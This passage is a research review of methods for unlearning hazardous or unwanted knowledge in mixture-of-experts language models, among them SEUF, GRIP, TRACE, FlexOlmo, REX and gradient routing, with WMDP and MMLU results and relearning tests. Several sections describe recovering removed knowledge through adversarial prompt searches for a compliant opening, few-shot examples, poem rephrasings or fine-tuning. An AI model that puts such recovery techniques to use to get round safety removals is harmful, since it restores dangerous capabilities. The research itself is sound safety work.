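| Method | WMDP, all weights trained | MMLU, all weights trained | WMDP, with SEUF | MMLU, with SEUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% | 33.9% | 29.9% | 50.1% |
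| Gradient difference | 29.6% | 29.7% | 24.5% | 53.0% |
| NPO | 34.5% | 46.1% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.4% | 53.5% |

SEUF raised the selectivity of gradient ascent from 0.5 to 1.2 and that of RMU from 0.7 to 2.6. Masking subjects in Monet had a selectivity of about 15 but removed only a quarter of the measurable knowledge. RMU with SEUF removed nearly all of it but also reduced the model's MMLU margin above guessing by about a sixth.

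In the RWKU tests, SEUF improved MMLU scores much more with RMU than with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's RWKU score from 42.4% to below 1% with or without SEUF, and the model's MMLU score was 57.1% with SEUF and 48.5% without. With RMU, SEUF raised the MMLU score from 24.2% to 59.8%, although the model forgot slightly less, with an RWKU score of 7.2% compared with 2.0% without SEUF.

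When Zhuang and colleagues combined SEUF with gradient ascent on WMDP, Mixtral had the best selectivity of the three models they tested, at about 5. Its WMDP score fell from 52.3% to 26.1% and its MMLU score from 68.9% to 63.6%. ESFT, an older method that trains several experts in each layer, was just as selective on Mixtral, but it trained 14% of the parameters, while SEUF trained a single expert, or 0.41% of the parameters.

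Each of these results comes from a single run. Zhuang and colleagues also chose the stopping point that best balanced the two scores, which probably makes every method look slightly better than it would in practice.

### One expert, several experts and a random expert

Zhuang and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on larger groups of high-affinity experts to check whether targeting just one works best. They compared MMLU scores at roughly equal forgetting.

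| Experts trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP task | Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU task |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 51.0% | 57.1% |
| Top three, different layers | 28.5% | 42.2% |
| Top six, same layer | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Top six, different layers | 25.7% | 38.7% |
| Top one and the shared experts | 35.5% | 24.5% |

Training only one expert worked best in both models. Training the shared experts was harmful, as expected, since they run on every token. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that changes within one layer partly cancel out, while changes in different layers disrupt several stages of processing at once. The DeepSeek-V2-Lite scores fit this, but in Qwen1.5-MoE, training six experts in one layer did worse than training six in different layers. Gradient ascent also has no retain loss, so nothing in the objective protects other abilities as the number of trained experts grows. The test therefore doesn't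 show that training one expert is best for methods that have a retain loss.

Which expert SEUF trains also matters less than one might expect. In another test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhuang and colleagues trained the top expert of one layer at a time. For five experts with affinity scores between 0.09 and 0.21, MMLU accuracy stayed between 54.4% and 54.9%. It fell only for the two experts with the lowest affinity scores, to 42.6% and 23.6%.

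Applying RMU to a randomly chosen expert in Qwen1.5-MoE left MMLU almost unchanged at 59.5% but lowered WMDP only to 35.1%, compared with 25.4% for the expert that SEUF chose. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the random expert gave slightly lower scores than the chosen one on both WMDP (27.2% versus 28.6%) and MMLU (51.8% versus 54.2%). Unlearning applied to a random expert can therefore be enough to bring accuracy in a whole field close to guessing.

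### Erasing knowledge or disrupting access to it

Changing one expert in one layer can lower a model's score on a whole field. This is surprising because when Dong and colleagues removed every expert that DeepSeek-R1 used mainly for science, the model kept about three quarters of its margin over random guessing.

The difference is probably that masking an expert mainly removes its contribution, whereas training can make the expert add something new that outweighs the other contributions and disrupts every later layer. RMU is designed to do this by pushing the vectors for forget text towards a random vector. Zhuang and colleagues multiplied that vector by 8,000 for Qwen1.5-MoE and by 32,000 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite when they combined RMU with SEUF.

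The controls also suggest disruption. If one expert held the knowledge, training a random expert or the top expert of another layer should have had much less effect. The test that changed only the routers shows that a model's score can fall to the level of guessing while all of its experts are intact.

As evidence that the knowledge is gone, Zhuang and colleagues report an automated attack that searched for text that would make the unlearned DeepSeek-V2-Lite answer RWKU questions. The attack ran 5,000 optimisation steps for each of 400 prompts, and the model's score stayed at 1%. But the chosen expert still had the highest affinity score in its layer during the attack, so it could have disrupted those answers too. A more informative test would be to mask the altered expert and ask the questions again. If the score recovered, the rest of the model must still have held the knowledge.

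Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that methods like SEUF only overwrite values inside experts that the released model keeps, and that later fine-tuning can restore what these methods remove.

### GRIP: protecting the routing of other text

Zhu and colleagues agree with SEUF that selection shift causes the problem, but they argue that its penalty discourages the shift without preventing it, and that training only one expert, as SEUF does, leaves knowledge in the others. GRIP therefore restricts how the routers can change and trains all the experts that run.

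If rⱼ is expert j's row in the router's matrix, the expert's raw score for a token with vector h is rⱼ · h. Changing the row by Δrⱼ therefore changes the score by Δrⱼ · h. For tokens from the retain set, GRIP requires

Δrⱼ · h = 0 if expert j originally ran on the token

Δrⱼ · h ≤ τ if it did not

where τ is the gap between expert j's score and the lowest score among the experts that ran. In the four-expert example, experts 1 and 2 must keep their scores of 1.39 and 1.10. Expert 3 scores 0.69, so its score can rise by up to 0.41 or fall by any amount. The router will then still pick experts 1 and 2 for that token.

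To enforce the rule, GRIP removes the part of each update that would break it. If a row must keep its score for the vector (1, 0) and a training step would change the row by (0.3, 0.5), GRIP applies only (0, 0.5). It checks only the current batch at each step, because checking the whole retain set would be too slow. With this check, training takes 1.71 times as long. A faster variant, which takes 1.21 times as long, trains without restriction and then recalculates the routers once so that they give retain text its original scores again.

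Zhu and colleagues compared the two variants with SEUF on Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested each half of GRIP separately. The table gives their results with RMU on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The last column comes from a test that forces the model to use its original experts.

| Limit on routing | Experts trained | WMDP | MMLU | Routing stability | WMDP gain with original experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
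| None | All that run | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 11 points |
| Penalty (SEUF) | One | 25% | 58% | 0.89 | 8 points |
| Penalty | All that run | 26% | 47% | 0.88 | 7 points |
| GRIP, during training | One | 27% | 60% | 0.96 | 7 points |
| GRIP, during training | All that run | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 3 points |
| GRIP, after training | All that run | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | Not tested |

GRIP kept the MMLU score within about five points of the original 70%. Training all the experts helped only with GRIP's stricter limit. With just a penalty, it lowered the score from 58% to 47%. With a single expert, the stricter limit raised the score by two points, which is too little to interpret from single runs.

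The pattern was similar for other unlearning methods and on Qwen1.5-MoE, the model Zhuang and colleagues had used. On that model, SEUF scored 53% on MMLU with a routing stability of 0.87, and GRIP's two variants scored 61% and 63% with stabilities of 0.94 and 0.99. Zhu and colleagues describe SEUF's anchor loss as a penalty on the router's weights, but in the original paper it applies to the routing scores, so they may have tested a somewhat different method.

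For the last column, the researchers took questions where unlearning had changed which experts were selected, and made the unlearned model use the original router's choices instead. After ordinary RMU, this raised the WMDP score from 26% to 37%, so some of the knowledge had survived in experts that the new router avoided. The score rose by 8 points with SEUF and 3 with GRIP.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GRIP achieves genuine erasure. The small gain from forcing the original expert selection shows that GRIP's forgetting depends little on avoiding those experts. But it doesn't rule out that the experts disrupt the output while the knowledge remains, because they keep their altered weights under forced routing and could still add a misleading vector.

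The paper also leaves unclear why the training-time variant works. A frozen router satisfies both of GRIP's conditions exactly, because it doesn't change, yet its routing stability was 0.57, compared with 0.96 for GRIP. One possible reason is that GRIP lets the router change how it handles the forget set. Training may then be able to lower the forget loss easily through the router, changing the experts less and disturbing later layers less. In that case, part of GRIP's success would come from the shortcut it is meant to prevent. The low gain under forced routing is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but measuring routing stability on the forget set would test this more directly.

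### Balancing the retain loss across experts

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), who introduce a method called TRACE in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, describe a different problem. The retain loss protects an expert only when retain text reaches it, and the experts that handle the forget set may receive very little retain text.

An expert's update under gradient difference depends on how often each kind of text uses it:

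update pressure = −p_f G_f + λ p_r G_r

Here p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, and G_f and G_r are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert runs on 40% of forget tokens and 4% of retain tokens. If the average gradients are the same size and λ is 1, the push to forget is ten times as strong as the push to retain. Raising λ to 10 would balance this expert, but an expert that runs on 10% of both kinds of tokens would then get ten times as much protection as it needs.

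TRACE first selects the experts that run unusually often on the forget set, using a standard rule for outliers (more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile). It trains only these experts, which can be in any layer. It then gives extra weight to the retain tokens that use them. For example, if one retain token in four uses a selected expert and half of the forget tokens do, doubling that retain token's weight brings the weighted share to 50%. The actual calculation balances many experts at once and limits how large the weights can grow.

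Xie and colleagues tested this on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions together, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
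| TRACE, selection only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE, complete | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

The complete method has the best selectivity of the three methods, about 20 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 17 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 2.7 and 1.9 for SEUF. However, Xie and colleagues trained SEUF with fewer, larger steps, which may explain part of its higher collateral loss.

Most of the improvement came from choosing which experts to train. The extra weighting, the paper's main new idea, added only 0.9 and 2.1 points on MMLU, and the models forgot slightly less with it. The weighting made more difference when the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to forget text and facts from the Harry Potter books. It raised the score for related knowledge that the model should keep from 55.2% to 66.0%, but the original model had scored only 62.5% before unlearning. The retain set came from a Harry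 Potter fan encyclopedia, so the model had learned some of the answers during unlearning.

These results contradict Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that training one expert works best. The retain loss may explain the difference, since TRACE uses one and Zhuang and colleagues didn't when they compared different numbers of experts. Xie and colleagues don't measure routing stability, so it isn't clear whether TRACE also prevents selection shift or only limits the harm from it.

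They also tried ordinary gradient difference with a retain set of biology and cybersecurity texts instead of Wikipedia. These texts activated more of the forget set's experts than Wikipedia did, and the model did about as well as with TRACE. A developer who can collect harmless text close to the unwanted subject may therefore not need to choose experts.

Choosing experts is also of little use if the unwanted material has none of its own. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Personas*, added three small experts to each layer of a language model and trained it to imitate 15 characters. The model used the experts in nearly the same way for every character, and restricting it to any one expert hardly changed its answers. When the researchers then used gradient difference to remove two characters, routing also shifted widely for the 13 they wanted to keep. They therefore trained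 the experts to differ between characters before removing any characters.

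## Experts trained on separate data so that they can be dropped

A developer can decide before training which expert learns from which data, rather than searching a finished model for a subject's experts. The developer can then withdraw a dataset by deleting its expert. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model this way, with one expert for each of seven datasets. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. However, a model trained without the news dataset could already write news fairly well, so deleting a dataset's expert doesn't necessarily remove the subject.

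### Assembling a model from separate experts

FlexOlmo lets organisations such as hospitals and banks contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Ai2 (2025), the research institute that developed it, says in its August newsletter that data owners can opt out even after the model is deployed.

1. The developer trains an ordinary model without experts on public text. Shi and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of web text, after filtering out news and creative writing.
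2. Each data owner builds a model with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward network. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains the other copy on the private data.
3. The owner also trains a row of the router's matrix for the new expert. The row starts as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents, and the public expert's row stays frozen.
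4. The developer places all the experts side by side and stacks their rows to form the router.

The seven datasets, which stood in for private ones, were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each new expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The finished model has eight experts per layer, including the public one, and runs four of them for each token.

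During training, each new expert competes only with the public one, so the router never learns to choose between, say, the news and mathematics experts. To compensate, Shi and colleagues add a negative number to each new expert's raw score. If the public expert scores 1.0 on a token and the news expert 1.1, adding −0.2 lowers the news expert's score to 0.9, below the public expert's.

The frozen public copy keeps the experts compatible. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score over 24 tasks fell from 46.7 to 38.8 without it, and the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

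### Withdrawing the news dataset

To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes that dataset's expert and router row from every layer. The rest of the model needs no further training. Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the news expert. They describe the result as a drop in news writing with minimal impact on other tasks.

Their other results suggest how much each withdrawal could remove. The "one dataset" columns in the table show copies of the public model trained further on a single dataset. Another language model graded the news and poems.

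| Test | Public model | Matching dataset only | Best other dataset only | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 (educational text) | 80.7 |
| Poem writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 51.8 (educational text) | 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 13.6 (educational text) | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 15.8 (mathematics) | 17.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 51.7 (educational text) | 54.3 |

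All seven private experts together raised the news score by only 4.7 points. Removing the news expert could lower the score by more than that, because training on the other datasets alone made the model much worse at news.

Mathematics would be a more demanding test. Neither the public model nor training on any other single dataset came close to the full model's mathematics score, so dropping the mathematics expert should remove most of the ability. Dropping the code expert might remove very little coding ability, since training on the mathematics data alone gave nearly the full model's code score. These estimates come from separate models, and the experts may behave differently when combined.

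### Removing a dataset and removing a subject

In FlexOlmo's basic version, only the owner's expert and its router rows are trained on the owner's data. Deleting them leaves the same model the developer would have had if the owner had never taken part. This assurance is stronger than any from masking or unlearning, because it follows from how the model was built and doesn't depend on a test detecting whatever remains.

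An optional last step slightly weakens the assurance. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier to find public documents that resemble each private dataset, then used those documents to tune all the router rows together. The rows that remain after a withdrawal therefore depend a little on the withdrawn data. The step raised the average score over all tasks only from 51.3 to 52.4, so a developer who needs a strict guarantee could skip it, or repeat it after each withdrawal.

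The guarantee also covers only the owner's copy of the data. The researchers designed their datasets not to overlap, but in practice people paste newspaper articles into Reddit posts, and the Reddit expert would learn from those. Anyone who downloaded the model before the owner withdrew the data still has the expert trained on it.

That matters if the expert has memorised private text. The researchers tested for memorisation by giving models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and generating ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for the model trained on mathematics alone, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on the dataset. The public model apparently reproduced some documents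 because their openings have only one likely continuation. Repeating the test after deleting the mathematics expert would show whether FlexOlmo's rate also falls to about 0.1%.

When a publisher's licence expires, removing its dataset is enough. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology is harder, because the public model may have learned the same facts from other text. The developer would have to find all the text on the subject in every dataset and use it to train only the removable expert. Shi and colleagues suggest using toxic text for research on toxicity classification and switching off its influence in public products, which would require the same sorting.

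### Separate experts for skills and behaviour

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. They started with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained one expert each for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

Freezing everything outside the experts no longer worked. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3 on tool use, about the same as a model with no such training. When the researchers also trained the embeddings and the output layer, it scored 46.4, because the model could learn the new tokens that mark a function call. They also had to unfreeze attention for reinforcement learning, which they used for mathematics and code. They then averaged the shared parts of the separately trained models and trained a new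 router on a small sample of instruction data from every field.

The researchers report scores as they add the experts one at a time. Comparing each model with the previous one shows roughly how leaving out the newest expert would change the scores.

| Expert left out | Other new experts present | Matching score with expert | Matching score without | Average change in the other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
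| Code | Mathematics | 48.1 | 20.2 | +0.7 |
| Tool use | Mathematics, code | 45.8 | 19.9 | −0.6 |
| Safety | Mathematics, code, tool use | 94.0 | 74.9 | +0.2 |

Removing an expert lowers the score in the matching category by 19 to 28 points but barely changes the average across the other categories. Individual categories vary more. For example, the chat score is 4.9 points higher without the code expert.

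Without its safety expert, the model still scores 74.9 on safety, far above the original chat model's 51.3. Much of this seems to come from the general instruction data that Morrison and colleagues mixed into every expert's training to preserve other abilities. A mathematics expert trained with that data scored 72.7 on safety, compared with 43.2 for one trained only on mathematical instructions at that stage. The model therefore learned to refuse harmful requests partly outside its safety expert.

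Deleting an expert from the merged model would also leave traces of its training, because the averaged attention layers and embeddings include its versions. To remove these traces, the developer would have to average the remaining versions again and retrain the router. The table compares models merged separately in this way, so it doesn't show the effect of simply deleting an expert from a finished model.

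### Expert groups that form during pretraining

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, object to assigning experts to subjects in advance because labels for pretraining text are hard to obtain and often ambiguous, and a fixed list of subjects may not suit later uses. They instead let groups of experts form by themselves, using only document boundaries.

For each training document, EMO averages the router's softmax values over all tokens and selects the d experts with the highest averages. Every token in the document must then choose its experts from this pool. Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool size is two and one expert runs per token. The router gives a two-token document these values:

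| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.25 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 3. The second token would normally use expert 4, but it now has to use expert 3.

Load balancing could spread each document over many experts, an effect that Lasy and colleagues described in ordinary models. Wang and colleagues therefore balance the load over a much larger and more varied set of documents, so that different documents can use different experts while each stays within its own pool.

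The researchers trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on 1 trillion tokens. Each has 127 routed experts per layer and one shared expert, and runs eight experts per token. They then kept only the experts most relevant to one field, such as physics or history, and tested the model on that field.

| Experts kept | Loss in EMO | Loss in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | Over 10 points |
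| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

Choosing experts by routing probability worked about as well in EMO as the more elaborate EASY-EP method. But when Dong and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1 heavily, choosing by routing scores alone had selected the wrong experts. EMO's experts also group text by subjects such as health, American politics and film reviews, while the standard model's experts group it by grammatical features such as prepositions and definite articles.

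Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, but leave this to future work. Their tests, like those of the pruned DeepSeek-R1, show which experts are enough for a field, but not whether the model loses its ability in that field without them.

Removing a field's group of experts may not remove everything the model learned about that field. In training, the researchers drew each document's pool size at random from between 8 and 127, so that the model would work with groups of any size. The average pool therefore contained more than half of the routed experts, and many experts outside a field's core group probably learned something about it, as did the shared expert, which processed every document. However, most pairs of fields used clearly different mixes of experts, with a cosine similarity below 0.4, compared with above 0.6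 in the standard model. Removing one field's group and testing all the fields would show how much knowledge of that field remains and whether the other fields are affected.

### Quality, size and the need to plan ahead

The separated models score somewhat lower than models trained jointly on the same data. The table gives the average over each paper's own tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

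| Model | Separated | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo, four experts | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Post-training experts | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| EMO | 38.9 | 39.8 |

The jointly trained model compared with FlexOlmo used about twice as much computation for training. When trained with equal computation on half the data, it scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo. On code, FlexOlmo and the post-training model each score 9.7 points below their jointly trained counterparts, a larger gap than in the averages.

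EMO has no more parameters than a standard model, but the other two models grow with each added expert. FlexOlmo's seven private experts increased the public model from 7 billion parameters to 37 billion, adding about 4.3 billion per dataset. Four experts run at once, so each token uses 20 billion parameters. The post-training model scored highest with all five experts running on every token. It did nearly as well with four, but with three its mathematics score fell from 55.1 to 19.5.

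The developer also has to plan the datasets around what might later need to be removed. FlexOlmo can drop the whole news dataset, but not one journalist's articles within it. To remove those, the developer would have to retrain the news expert without them, which still takes far less compute than retraining the whole model. Removing anything from the public text is harder, because every expert was trained to work with the public model. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, since upgrading their original model would mean retraining all the experts.

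REX, a method from Jin and colleagues, adds removable experts to a finished model and moves hazardous knowledge into them. It is meant to avoid having to decide before pretraining what should be removable, a requirement that also limits methods such as gradient routing.

1. The researchers measure how much more often each expert runs on hazardous text than on general text. They copy the experts with the largest differences to create the new ones, and weaken the originals.
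2. They continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts and the routers, and general text cannot use the new experts at all.
3. Two additional loss terms train the routers to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
4. The researchers delete the new experts before releasing the model.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the deletion lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points, a selectivity of at least 16. But some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts that the method doesn't retrain, such as attention, so Jin and colleagues finish with a light round of RMU unlearning.

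## Whether removed knowledge comes back after fine-tuning

Removal can be incomplete, as REX's leftover knowledge shows, and a low test score straight afterwards doesn't measure how much remains. Fine-tuning the model on a little of the removed material is a better check.

The most direct results come from small models without experts. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from such models in several ways, then trained them on biology again. After ordinary unlearning, a model regained its original performance with 13 million tokens of biology text, while models that had seen little biology in the first place needed 85 to 92 million.

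### Relearning after masking, pruning and unlearning

Switching the masked experts back on restores the ability at once, so a fine-tuning test is informative only if they stay off. The test then measures how much of the relevant knowledge the rest of the model contains. Results from Monet would be hard to interpret because its experts are built from shared halves, so fine-tuning the available experts also changes the weights of the masked ones.

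If the rest of a pruned model still held part of the subject, fine-tuning would restore the ability quickly at first, then more slowly once the model had to learn the missing part from the new text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite a finding by Lo and colleagues that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly. They suggest that finding exactly the right parts to prune may be too hard once a model has finished training.

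Some of the recovery after pruning may be unrelated to the removed subject. For example, the heavily pruned DeepSeek-R1 that gave no usable answers to medical questions might score higher on them after a little training on questions about any subject.

If unlearning has only steered text away from the experts that hold the knowledge, or made one expert disrupt the output, a small further change to the model could undo it. Even fine-tuning on an unrelated task might bring the knowledge back. Shilov and colleagues note that this has happened in earlier research. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, the model should need about as much text to relearn it as a model that had never learned it would need.

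### Designing a relearning test

A sound test measures whether training on some facts brings back others. Using a harmless subject, it could work as follows.

1. The researchers write questions about many separate facts and divide them into two groups, so that knowing one group doesn't reveal the answers to the other.
2. They fine-tune the model on a small amount of text that covers only the first group.
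3. At regular intervals, they test the model on the second group, the held-out facts.
4. They repeat the procedure on a similar model that never learned the subject.
5. They also fine-tune the original altered model on unrelated text, to see how much of the recovery is only repair of general damage.

A model can learn any fact in its fine-tuning text, so a correct answer about that fact afterwards doesn't show whether the knowledge had survived removal. Held-out facts, which are left out of the text, help test this. If the model regains them too, it must have drawn on something already in its weights.

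The comparison model is necessary because fine-tuning also teaches vocabulary, the format of the questions and general patterns that help with guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 held-out questions about mosses before the removal and 27% after it. Fine-tuning on other facts about mosses raises its score to 61%, while a model that never learned about mosses reaches 31% with the same training. A rough estimate of the share of knowledge that survived is

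(61 − 31) / (70 − 31) = 0.77

The removal would therefore have left about three quarters of the knowledge in the weights. If both models had reached 31%, the test would have found no sign of surviving knowledge. However, slow recovery is weaker evidence than fast recovery, because badly chosen training settings can also slow relearning.

For large models, a suitable comparison model, trained without the unwanted data, is rarely available. Zhu and colleagues point out that training one would cost as much as training the original, which is the cost unlearning is meant to avoid. The basic version of FlexOlmo is an exception, since deleting an owner's expert leaves a model that was never trained on that owner's data.

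Park and colleagues did not fine-tune Monet after any of their removals. Of these, the Python removal would be best for testing whether fine-tuning brings knowledge back. Masking left almost no Python ability, so there is a large loss to recover, and the researchers could train a comparison model of the same size on the other programming languages. The academic subjects would be less suitable because masking removed much less of them.

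### Testing SEUF and GRIP with prompts

The main texts of the SEUF and GRIP papers report no fine-tuning tests. Both groups instead tried to recover the knowledge with prompts. For SEUF, Zhuang and colleagues searched for text that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is the answer:", but the attack failed to raise the model's score. A model can produce that opening without knowing the answer, so the search targeted compliance more than knowledge.

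Zhu and colleagues used two simpler methods on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They either placed five example questions before each test question or rephrased the test question as a poem. The table shows the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | Ordinary question | With five examples | Rephrased as a poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on routing | 26% | 38% | 37% |
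| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 34% |
| GRIP | 24% | 28% | 29% |
| Model without experts | 25% | 27% | 28% |

On average, the changed prompts raised the score by 8.5 points with SEUF and 4.5 with GRIP, close to the gains from forcing the models to use their original experts. SEUF's apparent resistance to prompts in the first paper therefore doesn't hold for every model and test. The five examples may also have helped by showing the expected format, but this wouldn't explain the similar gain from the poems.

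Neither kind of test can replace fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it could stop an expert from disrupting the output and expose knowledge that no prompt had revealed.

These unlearned models also seem to differ from ones that never saw the data. Zhu and colleagues also made Qwen3-30B-A3B forget a set of news articles and compared it with the same model fine-tuned only on the articles it should keep. They measured how easily the probabilities each model assigned to text could distinguish the forgotten articles from articles outside the training data. A score of zero would have meant a match with the comparison model, but every unlearning method scored between −21 and −43, which indicates that it overcorrected. The model gave wrong answers about the forgotten articles, but it had also acquired an unusual response to their text. This doesn't prove that the knowledge survived,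 but a low score on questions about the forgotten articles is weak evidence of a clean removal on its own.

### Retraining a pruned model

Researchers often train pruned models further to improve performance, but usually on the subject they want to keep. *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) does this with a method called UMoE.

1. They run examples from one field, such as mathematics, through the model and score each expert by the average size of its output, weighted by its routing score.
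2. In each layer, they delete the half of the experts with the lowest scores.
3. They copy each remaining expert into one of the empty places, which restores the original number.
4. They add a small amount of random noise to both copies so that the two can develop differently.
5. They fine-tune the whole model on the field.

They compared Qwen3-30B-A3B models trained on 150,000 mathematics examples with and without this reorganisation. The reorganised model at first predicted its training text worse than the intact model, but within a few steps it predicted the text better. It later scored 43.0% on six mathematics competitions, compared with 37.9% for the intact model.

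This rapid recovery doesn't show that deleted knowledge comes back. The method keeps the experts most relevant to mathematics, so the early improvement is probably the model adjusting to its new arrangement. Later improvements can come from the roughly one billion tokens of training data. Since the model trains on mathematics throughout, we can't tell from its final score how much knowledge survived and how much it learned anew.

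Comparing relearning speeds by training steps would also be misleading. Each step contains 512 examples averaging 6,681 tokens, or about 3.4 million tokens in total, so four steps contain roughly as much text as the RMU-unlearned model needed to regain biology. Counting tokens from the removed field would give a better comparison.

After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, the half of the experts that UMoE would have deleted received 41.6% of the model's routing on mathematics, up from 25.7%. Yet when Li and Liu deleted the least important half of the fine-tuned model's experts, its average score fell by only 0.1 points. An expert can therefore run much more often after training without the model coming to depend on it.

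In the reorganised model, deleting the least important half lowered the score by 5.0 points, so the additional experts had become useful for mathematics in a single training run. Removing a field's experts would therefore not stop someone from teaching the field to other experts, though this might require a lot of text.

Researchers could test relearning directly by deleting the experts most relevant to mathematics, fine-tuning the model on a small set of problems and testing it on techniques absent from that set. Fine-tuning another copy with an equal number of random experts deleted would show how much of the recovery was repair of general damage. The comparison would be most useful if the first deletion removed most of the model's mathematical ability. Deletion might not do this, because many models can do without half of their experts.

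### Gradient routing: deciding where a model learns a subject

If a developer knows before training which subject to remove, the model can learn it in a part that the developer later deletes. Gradient routing does this by controlling which weights each text can change. A weight's gradient indicates how changing that weight would affect the model's error. In a simplified form, training changes each weight by

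change = −η × m × gradient

where η is the learning rate. Ordinary training always uses m = 1. Gradient routing can set m to 0 for certain combinations of weights and texts. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.4 and −0.2 and η is 0.1. Ordinary training changes them by −0.04 and +0.02. If the text is about biology and only the first weight belongs to the removable part, the second weight stays the same.

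Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers, directed much of the learning from selected words in these stories into the new neurons, and then deleted those neurons. A short round of training on other stories repaired some of the general damage from the deletion.

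One experiment measured relearning by training each model on 64 forest stories and recording its lowest prediction error on other forest stories. When every forest story had been labelled correctly, a model trained without forest stories was the most resistant to relearning. RMU caused the largest initial loss, but retraining reversed most of it. Gradient routing did no better than RMU after general damage to the models was taken into account. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

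Gradient routing did better when some of the forest stories had no label, removing more knowledge than any other method, including filtering, both before and after retraining. However, it also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and this decline grew with the amount of text the researchers had routed.

They also tried the method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, directing learning from 20 common virology-related tokens into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology-related text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the immediate damage was mostly general. After a short repair and retraining on two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 and 0.03, meaning that the typical probability assigned to the correct next token was about 17% and 3% lower than before the deletion. Some of the loss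 was therefore specific to virology, but the size of the remaining gap is hard to judge without a comparison model that had never learned the subject.

### Selective gradient masking and the return of biology

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. The earlier version blocks gradients as they pass through certain layers, which also alters the gradients of other weights. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and then discards the unwanted changes. It treats text differently depending on its label.

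| Text | Parts of the model that run | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Removable part only |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the removable part | The rest only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The models had 254 million parameters and were trained on English Wikipedia, in which biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. Its weights were set to zero after training.

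For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. They also applied RMU to a model trained on all the data. They then trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted held-out biology articles as well as the original model had.

| Removal method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
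|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. The SGTM model needed about two thirds as much biology text, and the RMU model less than a tenth. This is strong evidence that RMU left in the weights much of what supports biology knowledge. The results for SGTM and the two filtered models are too close to rank.

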